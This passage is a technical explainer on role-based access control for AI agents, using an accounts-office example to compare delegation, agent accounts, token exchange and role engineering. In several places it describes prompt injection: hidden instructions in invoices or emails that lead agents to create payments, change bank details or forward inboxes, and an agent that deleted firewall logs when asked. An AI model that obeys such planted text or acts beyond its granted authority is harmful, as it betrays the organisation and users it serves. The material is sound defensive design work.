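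A product can support general or limited hierarchies. In a general hierarchy, a role can inherit directly from several others. In a limited one, each role has at most one immediate junior, although several roles can share the same junior. The accounts office needs only a limited hierarchy, because Payment Preparer inherits from one role. A Manager role that inherited from both Payment Preparer and Supplier Editor would require a general hierarchy, and it would combine permission to change a supplier's bank account with permission to create a payment to it.

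The printed definition of a limited hierarchy also has a mistake. Li and colleagues observed that it would allow no more than two levels of roles. Taken strictly, it would rule out inheritance altogether. If a role *r* is senior or equal to two roles, the definition requires those two to be the same role. Because *r* is always equal to itself, it could not be senior to any other role.

Seniority between roles can be defined by permissions or by users. Under permission inheritance, the senior role has all the permissions of the junior one. Under user containment, everyone authorised for the senior role is also authorised for the junior one. The standard notes that some distributed systems manage the hierarchy centrally but let each local system set a role's permissions. In such a system, an administrator can still specify that every Payment Preparer is also an Invoice Reader, whatever the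 Invoice Reader role allows locally.

User containment guarantees that a Payment Preparer can do whatever an Invoice Reader can, but a role can have all of another role's permissions without inheriting from it. If the office added `read_supplier` to Payment Approver, that role would have every permission that Invoice Reader has, but approvers would not become Invoice Readers and would not get permissions added to Invoice Reader later. One sentence in the standard blurs this distinction by defining inheritance only as one role having all of another's privileges. Li and colleagues objected that two roles with identical permissions would then inherit from each other, which a partial order forbids.

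Hierarchies also complicate sessions. The hierarchy component changes `AddActiveRole` so that a user can activate inherited roles as well as assigned ones. It leaves `CheckAccess` unchanged, and `CheckAccess` looks only for permissions assigned directly to an active role. If a clerk activates only Payment Preparer, then under a literal reading the system allows `create_payment` but refuses `read_invoice`, which the office assigned to Invoice Reader. Automatically activating a senior role's juniors along with it avoids this problem, but the standard leaves that choice to the implementer. Two conforming products may therefore differ, so an office has to test what an agent can do with Payment Preparer active.

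### Agents as users

The 2004 standard defines a user as a human being "for simplicity reasons", though it says the concept could extend to machines, networks or "intelligent autonomous agents". This wording resembles the remark in the 1996 article by Sandhu and his colleagues. The 1999 model by Ferraiolo and colleagues defined a user simply as a human being.

The formulas would work equally well with agents, because USERS is a set of names and no function tests whether a name belongs to a person. An office can create an account for an agent, assign it the Invoice Reader role, and rely on `CheckAccess` to refuse a call to `approve_payment`.

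The definition does not specify whose permissions apply when an agent works for somebody. If Ruth asks an agent to check an invoice, the session could belong to Ruth or to the agent's account. In Ruth's session, the agent could use any of her active roles. In its own session, `CheckAccess` would not check her roles, so she might get the agent to do something she is not permitted to do herself. The model has no relation for one user acting on behalf of another. It also does not specify whether ten copies of an agent running at once are one user or ten, which matters for any rule that counts users.

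The standard also leaves a gap around responsibility. It describes a role as a job function that gives the user both authority and responsibility. An employer can discipline a clerk who misuses the Payment Preparer role, but if an agent misuses it, someone else has to be held responsible. NIST has not settled these questions either. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reported that NIST was asking whether an agent's permissions should adapt as its circumstances change, and had raised accountability as a concern.

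The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, argues in *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) that systems designed for people assume long-lived identities, coarse roles and trust that lasts the whole session after a single login, and that these assumptions fail for agents whose behaviour changes rapidly. The criticism applies only partly to the RBAC standard, because `CheckAccess` decides each operation separately and an organisation can make its roles as narrow as it likes. However, the active roles stay the same until someone changes them, so an agent that reads a malicious invoice halfway through a session still has every permission it had at the start.

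### The 2007 critique and the reply

Li, Byun and Bertino, computer scientists at Purdue University, considered the standard an important milestone with serious flaws. In the abstract of their article, they warned that vendors might use the same terms for different things in their RBAC systems, which would defeat the purpose of having a standard. They made five suggestions, and Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu answered each one in the same issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*. These three had written the original proposal and were defending their own work, but they acknowledged some technical errors and thanked the critics for finding them.

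The first change the critics wanted was to make sessions optional. Large organisations often use a central product to manage accounts on many other systems. Two such products, IBM Tivoli and SAM Jupiter, used roles to decide which accounts and group memberships each person should have, and made the changes on the other systems. People logged in to those systems directly, so the central product had no sessions and did not conform to the standard. Li and colleagues thought it odd that the standard excluded some of the most important applications of RBAC.

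Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu replied that sessions distinguish RBAC from ordinary groups. Without sessions, all of a user's roles are always active, which can violate least privilege. They added that a central product meets the standard in combination with the systems it manages, because logging in to one of those systems starts a session there. Their example, NIST's Role Control Center program, weakens this argument. When a user logs in to a system, the session includes the groups the program has given the user there. This satisfies the definition, but it doesn't show that users can leave an unneeded role inactive.

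The second suggestion was to accept products that allow only one active role at a time, such as the Informix database and Security Enhanced Linux. The standard excludes them because it requires that users be able to activate several roles at once. Li and colleagues argued that single-role activation is safer because an administrator can review each role by itself. If several roles can be active at once, Ruth's three roles allow seven combinations, and five roles would allow 31. Under single-role activation, if Ruth needs the permissions of two roles together, someone has to create a combined role, which makes the decision visible. With multiple active roles, the combination is available unless someone thinks to forbid it. The critics connected this to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that access should require explicit permission.

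The standard's developers deliberately left out products that let users activate only one role at a time. They expected this restriction to produce large roles that cover a whole job, since users would otherwise have to keep logging off and on. Some users might also end up with several accounts, which makes it harder to establish who did what. If users can combine roles, administrators can define small ones for particular tasks, and users can activate only what they need. Li and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They argued that a user with many small roles has just as much power in total, and that this power is harder to notice.

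Neither side offered measurements, and the answer probably depends on how people use the system. With an AI agent, single-role activation gives little protection if the model can switch roles during a task, because whatever it read in one role remains in its input after the switch.

The standard defines both UA and a function, `assigned_users`, that gives the users of each role. Either can be derived from the other, yet commands such as `AssignUser` update both. Li and colleagues' third suggestion was that the standard maintain only one and derive the other, so that the two would always match. The reply was that the extra functions make the model easier to read and that developers can store the data however they like. That is reasonable for a developer who understands the intention, but one who copies the specification literally must keep two records consistent.

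The fourth suggestion was that a system should record which links in a role hierarchy an administrator added and which ones follow from them. In an example from Li and colleagues, a company's Project Manager role inherits from both Engineer and Quality Assurance. Before a product release, an administrator temporarily makes Engineer inherit from Quality Assurance too. Because Project Manager now inherits from Quality Assurance through Engineer, the standard's formal definition no longer keeps the direct link. When the administrator removes the temporary link, project managers lose their Quality Assurance permissions.

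A system could instead preserve all the indirect links when it deletes a link, but this causes the opposite problem. If Architect inherits from Engineer, architects gain the Quality Assurance permissions during the release and keep them afterwards, although nobody decided they should have them. Recording which links administrators explicitly added would avoid both problems.

Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu doubted that changing the hierarchy was a sensible way to grant temporary access, and suggested delegation instead. They agreed that hierarchies needed more research, but saw no consensus on how to update them. They also wrote that when an administrator deletes a link, the standard keeps the indirect links. But the formal definition of `DeleteInheritance` removes them, and an annex allows either behaviour. Their own misreading of this point supports the critics' argument that the text was unclear.

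The last suggestion was to specify what inheritance means. Li and colleagues separated three possible effects of making Payment Preparer senior to Invoice Reader:

- **User inheritance:** a Payment Preparer is also authorised to use the Invoice Reader role, and can activate it alone.
- **Permission inheritance:** the Payment Preparer role has all the permissions of Invoice Reader.
- **Activation inheritance:** activating Payment Preparer also activates Invoice Reader.

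User inheritance helps with least privilege because a clerk who only needs to read invoices can activate Invoice Reader without Payment Preparer. With permission or activation inheritance, a clerk who activates Payment Preparer doesn't need to know that Invoice Reader exists. But under permission inheritance without activation inheritance, the clerk can use a junior role's permissions while the system records that role as inactive. A rule against having two particular roles active together can therefore miss some of the cases it should catch. Li and colleagues suggested always using user and permission inheritance, and adding activation inheritance wherever users can have several roles active.

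Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu objected that giving inheritance different meanings in different circumstances would confuse practitioners. They also argued that Li and colleagues were wrong to say that a user could not activate the junior role directly under activation inheritance alone, because the standard allows it. They concluded that the rest of the analysis was moot. But Li and colleagues were describing what would happen without user inheritance, which the standard includes, so the objection does not affect their argument. The loophole remains in any product that grants inherited permissions without activating the roles they come from.

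The reply ended its discussion of inheritance by saying that, in its authors' experience, the main problems users of the standard raised were about constructing roles and hierarchies in the first place. Researchers and practitioners broadly agreed that this task was difficult and costly.

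## Deciding whose authority an agent uses

Before an organisation designs roles for an agent, it has to decide whether the agent will have its own roles. The organisation can run the agent in the session of the person the agent works for, with that person's permissions. It can give the agent an account with its own roles. Or it can make the agent the person's delegate, with its own account but limited to the permissions that both it and the person have. Delegation needs a mechanism from outside the RBAC standard, because the standard has no relation for acting on someone's behalf.

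Suppose Daniel, a clerk in the accounts office, holds the Invoice Reader and Correspondent roles, and the office's agent holds the Payment Preparer role. Daniel asks the agent whether the bank details on an invoice match the office's record of the supplier.

| Tool | Running as Daniel | Using its own account | Acting as Daniel's delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_invoice` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `read_supplier` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
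| `send_email` | Yes | No | No |
| `create_payment` | No | Yes | No |

The task needs only the two reading tools. If the agent runs as Daniel, it can also send email. If it uses its own account, it can create payments, which the office does not allow Daniel to do. If it acts as a delegate, it has exactly the tools it needs, but this is partly luck, because Daniel's roles and the agent's overlap only on those two tools.

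### Running as the person

Running the agent in Daniel's session takes the least work. Nobody has to create an account or design a role, and the agent cannot do anything for Daniel that he could not do himself. If he moves to another department and loses a role, the agent loses it too.

However, Daniel's roles give him access for his whole job, and any one request needs only a small part of that access. He may have been able to read supplier records and send email for years without causing trouble, because he would not obey a line in an invoice telling him to send those records to a stranger. An agent might follow that instruction. Permissions that are reasonable for a person can therefore be too broad for an agent doing some of that person's work.

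RBAC sessions can partly solve this problem. Daniel could start a separate session for the agent with only Invoice Reader active, which would remove the agent's access to `send_email`. This works only if the model cannot activate Correspondent and the agent does not have Daniel's password, which it could use to open another session. Sessions also limit permissions only by whole roles. A Payment Approver who wants an agent to look something up in the ledger has to activate `approve_payment` along with `read_ledger`, because the office put both in one role.

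NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post that Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo published in August 2026, describes giving agents personal or company credentials as a common pattern. People also commonly run agents on their own computers, under their own accounts, to help with programming, spreadsheets or presentations. Fisher and Galluzzo object to both practices because the systems that receive the agent's requests cannot distinguish them from the person's. This matters most for financial transactions and health records, where an organisation may need proof of who did what. For agents that run locally, Fisher and Galluzzo suggest a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and programs the agent can reach.

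An agent can also acquire a person's credentials during a task. MCP has a feature called elicitation for asking the user for more information. This is useful when a request is ambiguous, but it could also be used to ask for a password, and a user who entered one would let the agent impersonate them. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information.

An agent that uses a person's authority is also hard to run when that person is away. If the office wants an agent to match invoices to suppliers overnight, running it as Daniel means leaving his session open or storing his password. The job will then stop when he leaves the company.

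### Using its own account, and the confused deputy

Giving the agent its own account solves several of these problems. The office can give the agent a role that fits its work and suspend the account without locking anyone out. The agent can run overnight, and its actions do not appear under a clerk's name.

A problem arises when Daniel, who is not a Payment Preparer, asks the agent to create a payment. The system checks the agent's session, finds the Payment Preparer role active and allows the call. It never checks Daniel's roles. He does not need to steal a password or trick the model, because preparing payments is the agent's job. In practice, everyone who can message the agent can use its role.

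This is an example of a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in a 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and could choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also saved statistics about its use, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files in the compiler's directory, which also contained the company's billing records. A customer chose the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

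The customer had no permission to change the billing file, and the compiler worked as its programmers had designed it to. Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. When it opened a file, it had no way to specify which authority to use, and the operating system accepted either.

Hardy's remedy was to use capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object that also carries permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a customer without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one on. In RBAC, a request contains only the name of an object, and the system looks up the permissions of whoever makes the request. A program that accepts names from one party and uses permissions from another can therefore be misled in the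 same way as the compiler.

An AI agent is more exposed than Hardy's compiler, which took file names from its users. The agent bases its whole course of action on text, some of which comes from outsiders. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent uses the human user's authority to act on untrusted content returned by a tool. The Australian Signals Directorate's patching agent, which deleted firewall logs at an employee's request, fits the original pattern because no injection was involved.

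The office can make an agent with its own account safe by giving it only permissions that everyone who can instruct it already has. An agent open to all staff might then hold only the Invoice Reader role. If the agent needs more permissions, as an overnight payment job would, the office has to restrict who can instruct it and treat those people as holding its role. The agent still reads invoices from suppliers, so this restriction does not remove the risk from injected text.

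### Acting as a delegate

A delegate can use a permission only if both the person and the agent have it. If perms(*u*) is the set of permissions available to the user and perms(*a*) is the set available to the agent, then the agent's effective permissions are the intersection of the two:

effective(*u*, *a*) = perms(*u*) ∩ perms(*a*)

For Daniel and the agent, this gives:

{`read_invoice`, `read_supplier`, `send_email`} ∩ {`create_payment`, `read_invoice`, `read_supplier`} = {`read_invoice`, `read_supplier`}

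The office has to intersect the permissions of the user and the agent, not their roles. Suppose a Payment Approver uses an agent that holds Invoice Reader. The two have no role in common, even through inheritance, but both may call `read_invoice`. A system that compared only their roles would refuse a call that each is allowed to make.

Comparing permissions only by tool name can grant too much access. If Daniel may read invoices only for the northern branch and the agent may read them for every branch, both have access to `read_invoice`, but the intersection of their permissions covers only northern invoices. A check based on the tool's name alone would let Daniel read southern invoices through the agent. The comparison therefore has to include the objects that each permission covers.

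The office also has to decide which of Daniel's permissions count. If it uses the roles active in his current session, the agent has no permissions after he logs out. Using his assigned roles lets the agent keep working. The system should then look up those roles at each call, so that the agent's access narrows as soon as an administrator removes one.

An intersection is sometimes too strict, because many useful programs exist to give people controlled access to things they can't use directly. Hardy's compiler needed to write its statistics file, and its customers presumably had no permission to write there themselves. An intersection would have stopped the compiler from overwriting the bills, but also from saving its statistics. The accounts office would have a similar problem if it wanted to let Daniel ask whether it had paid a supplier, because the answer is in the ledger and Daniel may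 not call `read_ledger`. The office could give him the whole ledger, or let the agent read the ledger on its own authority and hope that it reveals only what it should. A better solution would be a new tool that returns only whether an invoice has been paid, which the office could safely let both Daniel and the agent use. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's deposit program for bank tellers worked on the same principle.

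Intersecting the user's and agent's permissions also doesn't prevent misuse of a permission that both have. If Daniel became a Payment Preparer and asked the agent to read an invoice, a hidden instruction in the invoice could still lead the agent to create a payment he didn't ask for, because both he and the agent may create payments. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the check to cover the scope of the task as well as the parties' permissions. They recommend tracking, throughout the system, who passed authority to whom and where the content behind a proposed action came from. For example, the agent may be able to rely on an invoice for an amount but not for authorization to make a payment.

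Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for more than one party within a single task. If Daniel and a manager ask for a joint report, the cautious course is to use only the permissions that the agent and both readers share, though a large group may share very few. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise the related problem of how an organisation can determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the combined answer. Two records that Daniel may read separately could reveal something confidential when combined.

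An agent's memory can bypass the intersection. If the agent reads the ledger for a manager and keeps the contents in its input, it can later repeat them to Daniel without calling a tool, so no permission check takes place. An office that uses one agent for many people therefore needs to keep each person's conversation and stored notes separate.

### Passing work to sub-agents

An agent can pass parts of a task to other agents, called sub-agents. Surapani and colleagues describe layers of authority that run from the human user, through the organisation that deploys the agent, to the main agent, its sub-agents and finally the tools. They hold that in a well-formed system authority only shrinks as it passes along. If a sub-agent could do more than the agent that called it, the calling agent, or an attacker who had misled it, could get around the calling agent's limits by using the sub-agent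 as a confused deputy.

Repeating the intersection at each step ensures that permissions never grow. If a user *u* starts a chain of agents *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the permissions of the last one are:

effective(*u*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) = perms(*u*) ∩ perms(*a*₁) ∩ … ∩ perms(*a*ₙ)

Intersecting with another set can only remove permissions. Suppose Daniel's agent passes the supplier check to a sub-agent that normally maintains supplier records and so holds the Supplier Editor role. Daniel and the first agent have `read_invoice` and `read_supplier` in common. The sub-agent's own permissions are `read_supplier` and `edit_bank_details`, so for this task it can use only `read_supplier`. If it used all the permissions of its own role, the first agent could pass on an instruction hidden in the invoice, and the sub-agent could then change the supplier's bank details.

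The same calculation limits a group of sub-agents. If all their authority came through the first agent, each one's permissions are a subset of those Daniel and the first agent share, so the group's combined permissions are too.

Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation in real systems can branch, merge and pass between agents of equal standing instead of following a simple chain. Merges need particular care. If one agent gives a sub-agent authority to read supplier records for Daniel, and another gives it authority to send email for a manager, the sub-agent should not combine the two, because it could then email the records even though neither request allowed that. It is safer to attach each authority to its own task and check each call only against the authority for its task.

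### Tokens that name both parties

For any of this to work, the program that receives a request has to identify both who started the task and which agent is calling. Online systems usually carry this information in a token, a piece of data that a trusted server issues and the caller presents with its request. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for issuing tokens that let one program use a service on somebody's behalf. According to Booth and colleagues, MCP uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents.

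An extension called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, can produce a token that names both Daniel and the agent:

1. Daniel signs in, and the agent's software receives a token that identifies him.
2. The agent's software obtains another token that identifies the agent.
3. It sends both to an authorisation server and asks for a token to use with the invoice system.
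4. The server applies the office's policy and returns a new token. Its `sub` field (for subject) names Daniel, its `act` field (for actor) names the agent, and its `scope` field lists what the agent may do, such as reading invoices.

The standard calls this delegation. It also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only Daniel. The invoice system then cannot detect that an agent is involved, much as if Daniel had shared his password, although the token can still have a narrow scope and a short life.

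To limit the agent to what both parties named in a token may do, either the authorisation server has to calculate the intersection of their permissions when it issues the token, or the program that enforces the limit has to do so when the call arrives. Naming both parties is not enough, because an invoice system that looked up only the `sub` field would give the agent all of Daniel's permissions, and one that looked up only the `act` field would recreate the confused deputy problem.

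When the first agent passes work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent can exchange the token for a new one, in which `act` names the sub-agent and contains a nested `act` field naming the first agent. An investigator can read the whole chain from this token. Under the standard, however, services must base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as informational. A service that follows this rule will not limit the sub-agent to the first agent's permissions, so the authorisation server has to narrow the scope at each exchange. The standard leaves that to the server's policy.

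If the first agent handed over its own token, the sub-agent could do everything the token allows. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend short-lived tokens with narrow scopes that work with only one service. They also point to an OAuth extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which ties a token to a cryptographic key, so that a thief who copies the token from a log cannot use it without the key.

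NIST's August post identifies several newer proposals that build on these standards. Transaction Tokens, an IETF draft, would carry the original user's identity and the details of the request through a series of internal services. The aim is for authority to shrink as people and agents pass it on. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant would let a company's sign-in system vouch for an employee to other applications, so the company could decide centrally which applications an agent may use on the employee's behalf. The IETF's WIMSE group is working on identities for programs that run across several systems.

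That last effort builds partly on SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs. Such a framework lets ten copies of the accounts agent share one set of roles while each has its own short-lived credential. The office can then cut off one misbehaving copy and leave the other nine running.

### NIST's 2026 project on agent identity

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues came out in February 2026 from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds and documents example security systems using commercial products. It proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents and invited comments until 2 April. The project would cover agents inside organisations, such as office assistants, security tools and programming agents, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

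The paper covers how to handle authority when an agent acts on someone's behalf and how to tie an agent's identity to a person's, but it does not recommend any one of the three arrangements. Some of its wording weighs against having agents log in as their owners. Its aims include having access systems distinguish agents from humans and linking particular users to the agents working for them, and both would be difficult if agents used their owners' passwords.

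More than 600 formal responses arrived, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the description of a conference talk given that November. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a published summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. (SI stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI.)

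Fisher and Galluzzo drew the topics of their August post from these comments and from discussions with people in the field. They want agents to have "their own unique identifiers, credentials, and associated entitlements", tied to the user or system that operates them. This rules out running an agent under a person's credentials. Their proposal is closest to delegation, particularly because they also want authority to shrink when someone passes it on. However, they do not say that an agent should be limited to the permissions it shares with its user. An agent operated by another system, with no person behind the request, would in effect use its own account.

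The post's argument is based on long experience with shared passwords and stolen keys, and it includes no measurements comparing the arrangements. The argument is strongest for companies, which can register their own agents. Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that a business that serves the public has little control over the agents its customers use, and may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using that customer's password. They expect people to keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is also the easy one.

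They are also wary of making up for weak permissions by asking a person to approve each new access. Attackers already exploit a similar weakness in login systems by sending people approval requests until they accept one. An agent that asks too often could train its user to click "allow" without reading, which would make the approval poor evidence that the user had agreed to the access.

Some respondents to another consultation, run by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on agent security, also supported separate agent identities. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation among the supporters of giving agents their own verifiable credentials and limited authority. Okta sells identity management, so its support is not surprising. The institute also reports a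 consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

NIST continued its series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), written with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy. In its August post, NIST had said that the next instalment would cover principles of identity and authorisation for agents. The NCCoE also plans to build a demonstration of how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents.

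In the February paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions its work will require. An office faces this question whichever arrangement it chooses. Making the agent a delegate keeps it within its user's permissions, but someone still has to decide what the agent's own roles should contain.

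## Working out roles and permissions for agents

The RBAC standard specifies what a system does with roles once they exist, but an organisation has to work out which roles it needs and which permissions each should have. This work is called role engineering. The organisation can start from the tasks people do and work out which permissions those tasks require. It can also look for patterns in records of existing permissions, which is called role mining. With AI agents, it can also take a tool away and see whether the agent can still do its job, which would be hard to try on staff.

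### How much work roles save

Suppose a company runs 60 agents that each need 12 permissions. Granting these directly takes 60 × 12 = 720 entries. If the agents do only five kinds of work, the company can define five roles with 12 permissions each, which takes 5 × 12 = 60 entries, and then assign each agent one role, which takes another 60. The total is 120 entries instead of 720.

Permissions are easier to change when agents share a role. If 12 agents with the same role all need a new tool, an administrator adds the permission once instead of 12 times. But a permission added to the role by accident also goes to all 12 agents.

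The work of 60 agents may not divide neatly into five jobs. The company could merge jobs that differ slightly, but some agents would then have permissions they don't need. A large organisation may need many roles even when people share them. NIST's *Role Engineering and RBAC Standards* describes a European bank with more than 50,000 employees, where a project identified about 1,300 roles, or one for roughly every 40 people.

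### From tasks to permissions

*Role Engineering* (Coyne, 1996) describes an early method for defining roles. An analyst lists what people do on the system as verb-object pairs, such as "issue payment". The analyst then groups the activities that one person should perform, names and describes each group, and removes duplicates. Next, the analyst finds the smallest set of permissions for each role. Finally, the analyst simulates people's work to check that the roles allow it.

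Finding the smallest set is the hard part, and *A Scenario-driven Role Engineering Process for Functional RBAC Roles* (Neumann and Strembeck, 2002) describes a more detailed way to do it. The process starts with scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of someone using the system to reach a goal. For each step, the analyst records the operation the person performs and the object they perform it on as a permission. One or more scenarios make up a task, and the tasks of one type of worker make up a work profile. The analyst turns these profiles into roles, merging any that overlap too much. According to NIST, the US Department of Veterans Affairs based the role engineering for its hospitals on this process.

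Neumann and Strembeck mentioned that the party performing a scenario could be "an autonomous agent". Suppose the accounts office wants an agent to go through each day's invoices and prepare payments for those that are in order. A clerk who knows the work could describe it like this:

| Step | Operation and object | Existing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Read, invoice | `read_invoice` |
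| Find the office's record of the supplier | Read, supplier record | `read_supplier` |
| Compare the two | None | None needed |
| Check that the office has not already paid | Read, payment status of one invoice | Only `read_ledger`, which shows all the accounts |
| Prepare the payment | Create, payment | `create_payment` |
| Pass a doubtful invoice to a clerk | Add, entry in the clerks' queue | Only `send_email`, which can reach anyone |

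The Payment Preparer role covers three of these steps, and the comparison needs no permission. Adding `read_ledger` and `send_email` would cover the other two, but it would also let the agent email the company's accounts to a stranger. The office would do better to write two small tools. `check_paid` returns yes or no for a single invoice, and `flag_invoice` puts an invoice number in the clerks' queue with a reason from a fixed list.

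The office can define a new role, Invoice Matcher, with these two tools and the three that Payment Preparer already has. Listing all five permissions separately takes slightly more work than having the role inherit from Payment Preparer, but it prevents the agent from also receiving any permissions the office later adds for its human clerks.

The scenario also records why the agent has each permission. Neumann and Strembeck recommended keeping links from permissions to the steps that need them, so that an organisation can find what to change when the work changes. If the office later stops using the clerks' queue, it can see that the agent no longer needs `flag_invoice`.

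*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a similar procedure for agents, based on the data each process uses. The designer groups processes, gives each group a role with access to all the data its processes use, and checks that no role can access data its processes don't need. If a role fails the check, the designer divides the work more finely. A single agent could fill all the roles, but this would lose most of the protection the division provides.

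All these methods assume that someone can describe the work in advance. This is reasonable for matching invoices, but less so for an agent that helps programmers with whatever they ask. Even in the accounts office, the agent might do the task in a way the clerk never thought of, or receive an invoice that the scenario does not cover. Coyne's final step, simulating the work with the proposed permissions, therefore matters more for an agent. It is also easier, because the office can run the agent hundreds of times on copies of old invoices.

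A role includes the permissions for an agent's whole job, but each step needs only some of them. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends using a role as the outer limit and granting individual tools for each step within it. The recommendation is for agents that write a complete plan before reading any outside material. Software then carries out the plan and makes each tool available only for the step that uses it. With this design, the Invoice Matcher could not create a payment while reading an invoice, but an altered amount on the invoice could still be carried into the payment.

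### Narrow tools and general tools

A narrow tool resembles a transaction as defined in Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 paper, a program bound to the data it may access. The programmer who wrote `check_paid` limited it to reading one field of one record, so an administrator who adds it to a role can tell what access it grants.

A general tool can let an agent do more than its job requires. Suppose the office saved time by replacing the Invoice Matcher's tools with one called `run_sql`, which runs any command on the accounts database. The agent could still match invoices, but it could also change bank details and mark payments as approved. The role would look smaller because it had one permission instead of five, but it would allow far more. A shell has the same effect on a larger scale because it runs any command on a computer.

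Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a tool called `execute_sql` that accepts one or more SQL statements, with examples that include creating databases and granting roles. Google Cloud says a caller needs the permission `cloudsql.instances.executeSql`. That one permission covers both reading a single row and deleting a table. The tool runs its commands through a database account, so the office can still set limits there. If that account may only read the supplier table, the database will refuse a command to change it. RBAC inside the database can therefore protect the data even when the agent's own role permits safe and dangerous commands alike.

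OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from a software security non-profit, recommends giving agents narrow tools and limited permissions. An agent that needs to write a file should have a tool for writing files rather than a shell, which would also let it run any other command. An agent that recommends products should reach the database through an account that can only read the products table. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* likewise advises app makers to choose single-purpose tools over one that can execute any shell command. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency ranks third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, after prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information.

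Many organisations install tools that others have written, and these often do more than the job requires. In one of OWASP's examples, an AI personal assistant needs to read its user's email to summarise it, but the developer chooses a plug-in that can also send messages. An attacker emails the user a hidden instruction, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it. Either a plug-in that could only read mail or a token limited to reading would have prevented the forwarding.

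Narrow tools take time to write and maintain, and they can't cover some kinds of work. For example, a programming agent may need to run commands that nobody can list beforehand. A role can then control which agents get a shell, but the computer they run on has to limit what they do in it.

### When there is no single smallest set

Least privilege seems to assume that every task has one smallest sufficient set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested this assumption on the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. Xu calls a set of permissions sufficient if it allows every operation in the task, and calls a sufficient set minimal if no other sufficient set allows only part of what it allows. A task can have several minimal sets, each allowing something that the others do not.

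This was the case for 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, depending on the type of authorisation, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. Xu generated the tasks from the way the companies group their operations, so the figures do not measure how often working agents face such a choice.

One of the Google tasks is to read the description of a project in BigQuery, a data analysis service. One permission that is enough for this task allows 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. Another allows 565 read-only operations across 27 services. An organisation worried about damage to its data would choose the second, while one worried about leaks would probably choose the first.

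Microsoft gives most Graph permissions a privilege level from 1 to 4, but these ratings do not always distinguish broad permissions from narrow ones. For one task, Xu found two minimal permissions at level 4, one of which gave access to 355 operations and the other to 11. When Xu asked six leading AI models to choose from lists of sufficient permissions, they picked a minimal set in 99% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22% of the decisions, another option on the list was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk, which included the number of operations and services reached. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions.

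### Role mining

An organisation that already has hundreds of accounts may not want to write scenarios for all of them. Role mining starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each permission, where 1 means that the user has the permission and 0 means that they do not. An algorithm then looks for a set of roles that would produce the same table. Suppose the accounts office has five agents and has given them permissions directly:

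| Agent | `read_invoice` | `read_supplier` | `edit_bank_details` | `send_email` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three roles reproduce this table exactly:

- Role 1 = {`read_invoice`, `read_supplier`}, for agents A, C and E
- Role 2 = {`read_supplier`, `edit_bank_details`}, for agents B, D and E
- Role 3 = {`send_email`}, for agents C and D

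Two roles would not be enough, because an agent could hold the first, the second or both, which gives at most three different rows, and the table has five. The three roles also happen to match Invoice Reader, Supplier Editor and Correspondent, which the office defined for its staff. Roles don't reduce the number of entries in such a small table, because five grants and eight assignments make 13, the same as the number of 1s.

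In the standard's notation, the algorithm has to find a user assignment UA and a permission assignment PA for which

UPA = { (*u*, *p*) | (*u*, *r*) ∈ UA and (*p*, *r*) ∈ PA for some role *r* }

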